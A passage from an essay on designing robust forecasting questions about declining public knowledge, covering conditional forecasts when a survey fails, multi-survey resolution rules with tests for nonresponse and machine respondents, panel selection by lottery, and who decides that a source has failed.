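| No harm, survey fails | 15% | 2% |
| Probability of harm if the survey is sound | 50% | 31% |
| Probability of harm if the survey fails | 50% | 93% |

Forecasters A and B are equally worried about harm, but A thinks surveys fail for reasons unrelated to it, such as budget disputes, while B thinks the harm usually causes the failure. If the platform annuls the question when the survey fails, and rulings are otherwise correct, A should forecast 50% on the main question and B should forecast 31%. A sponsor who saw only these numbers would wrongly conclude that B was less worried. B's view gives the sponsor a much stronger reason than A's to protect the survey and to treat its failure as a warning.

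Forecasters can give three probabilities instead of filling in all four combinations. These are the probability that the survey fails, the probability of harm if it doesn't, and the probability of harm if it does. Forecaster B would give 30%, 31% and 93%. The overall probability of harm is then 0.70 × 0.31 + 0.30 × 0.93, or about 50%.

The platform can score the first two numbers normally. It can score the third only if someone establishes the truth after the survey has failed, which a random audit might do for a few questions. Forecasters therefore have the least incentive to be careful about the number that matters most in a crisis. A question with three parts also takes more work to answer, so it will probably attract fewer forecasters.

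The companion question measures only failures that the tests can detect, because a survey could pass every test and still be wrong. The sponsor should state in the question that "sound" means "passed the tests".

### The survey question, rewritten

The original question relied on one survey and one panel. A stronger version would be: "Between 2026 and 2032, will the share of adults who can correctly answer the 2026 question set without help fall by at least ten percentage points?" This question is about the actual share, and surveys are only evidence of it.

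| Part | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The national survey, a prepaid university survey and a foreign institute's survey each question 2,000 adults in 2026, 2029 and 2032. The middle of the three measured falls decides the question. | Two additional surveys |
| Test of refusals | Each survey sends interviewers to 600 people who refused to take part. It fails if their score differs from the respondents' by more than five points. | Expensive visits, and some false failures |
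| Test for machines | Interviewers visit 400 people listed as online respondents. The survey fails if they can't confirm at least 98% of them. | Less privacy |
| Test of the answer key | The 2026 and 2032 keys must lead to the same ruling. | More cases for the panel |
| Trigger | A survey drops out if it fails a test or has published nothing by 30 June 2033. | A later ruling |
| Fallback | If two surveys remain and agree, their answer stands. Otherwise the panel rules from the archive or annuls the question. | More annulments |
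| Final resolver | A lottery picks five people from a list of 20 that several bodies drew up in 2026. None may have a stake in the answer. Removing a survey or ruling from the archive takes four votes. | Fees, and a minority can block a decision |
| Reopening | A new panel may correct the public record until mid-2035 if someone altered the evidence. | Less certainty for forecasters |
| Companion question | A separate resolver rules on whether at least two surveys passed every test. | A second question to run |

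If every survey fails, the question doesn't resolve Yes automatically, because that would count a budget dispute as a loss of knowledge.

These rules would be expensive. The two extra surveys would cost $1.8 million over three rounds, assuming $150 per interview. Interviewing people who had refused would add about $2.2 million for all three surveys, at $400 per visit. Few sponsors would spend $4 million on one question. Using the same surveys for 40 questions would reduce the cost to $100,000 each, but a single failure could then damage all 40.

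### Four failures and a harder one

*A funding gap* stops the national survey in 2032. The true share of informed adults has fallen from 60% to 48%. Two surveys remain, because the university already has its money and the foreign institute doesn't depend on the government. Sampling error matters because the true fall of 12 points is only slightly above the ten-point threshold. Both surveys would report a fall of at least ten points about 81% of the time, and both would wrongly report a smaller fall about 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases they would disagree and the panel would have to decide. The original question would have been annulled, or would have resolved No under a clause that carried forward the 2026 figure.

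If a captured agency reports a fall of only three points and the other two surveys find 12, the middle value is 12 and the question resolves Yes. Nobody has to prove manipulation or accuse the government, which is a large advantage over a rule that requires a finding of capture. A more determined government might refuse the foreign institute its permit, leaving two surveys that show falls of three and 12 points. Their average, 7.5, would produce a wrong No. The rule requires the two surveys to agree instead of averaging them, so this case goes to the panel.

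*Machine respondents* supply 10% of the national survey's answers and get 95% of them right. The survey then reports about 53% correct, a fall of seven points. Interviewers who visit 400 supposed respondents should fail to confirm about 40. The rule allows only eight, so it excludes the survey. The home interviews are much safer, though an interviewer paid by the form could still have a chatbot fill some in. To catch this, supervisors would need to call back a random sample of households.

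*A compromised panel* has less to decide under these rules, because the surveys settle most cases. Suppose someone has bribed five of the 20 people on the list. A lottery for the five seats has about a 7% chance of picking at least three of them and a 0.5% chance of picking at least four. Requiring four votes therefore makes it much harder for them to throw out a good survey. But it also lets two compromised members block the removal of a bad survey, and the chance of picking at least two is about 37%. The middle-value rule limits the damage from one bad survey, but not from two.

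Unlike these failures, distrust could affect all three surveys at once. If uninformed adults become less willing than others to talk to any interviewer, all three surveys will report about 54%, as the original survey did, and their agreement will look convincing. The test of refusals is meant to detect this problem, because respondents would score about ten points higher than the people who refused. With 600 visits and 1,000 or more respondents, a survey with this gap would fail the test about 98% of the time, while a survey without it would fail about 5% of the time.

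All three surveys would probably drop out, and the panel would turn to the archive. If nearly everyone who had refused talked to the visiting interviewers, adding their answers to the respondents' would recover the true 48%, and the panel could rule Yes. But the most distrustful people would probably refuse again. The visits might then miss the gap altogether, in which case the question would resolve No with three surveys in agreement.

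### Who decides that a source has failed?

Every safeguard in the new question depends on someone applying it. Someone must confirm that the surveys failed, and someone else might have to decide whether the panel did its job. A judge added at any stage to check their work would need checking too.

Leaving the decision to a large group doesn't remove the problem. The Polymarket Guide describes UMA's voters as inconsistent about when to require the official source. The rules for markets on a Detroit motor race and New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed credible news reports. Voters insisted on official confirmation for the race but accepted news reports for the primary.

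Financial contracts end the regress by declaring a stopping point. For LIBOR, the trigger was an FCA announcement, which anyone could check, and nobody had to prove the FCA right. The Treasury Secretary's choice of index is final for the same practical reason. This is enough to settle payments, but it doesn't establish that the decision was correct, and a sponsor who wants to learn about the harm needs more.

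The rewritten question makes each stage easier to judge than the one before. It is hard to judge whether a country has lost knowledge, easier to calculate whether two groups' scores differ by more than five points, and easier still to check whether the survey office published those scores by 30 June 2033. Outsiders could make that last check themselves, so they could tell if a judge lied about it. But narrow tests can miss failures that nobody anticipated in 2026. A broad power to reject any "unsound" source would let judges act on those failures, but it would also let them reject results they disliked.

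Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all rely on one assistant, so the rules eventually have to let the panel stop without an answer. If the surveys fail and four of its members can't agree on what the archive shows, the panel should annul the main question and publish its reasons. The companion question would still resolve, so the sponsor would learn that the evidence had broken down. The sponsor's only estimates of the probability of harm in that situation would be ones like Forecaster B's 93%, which nobody had been able to score.
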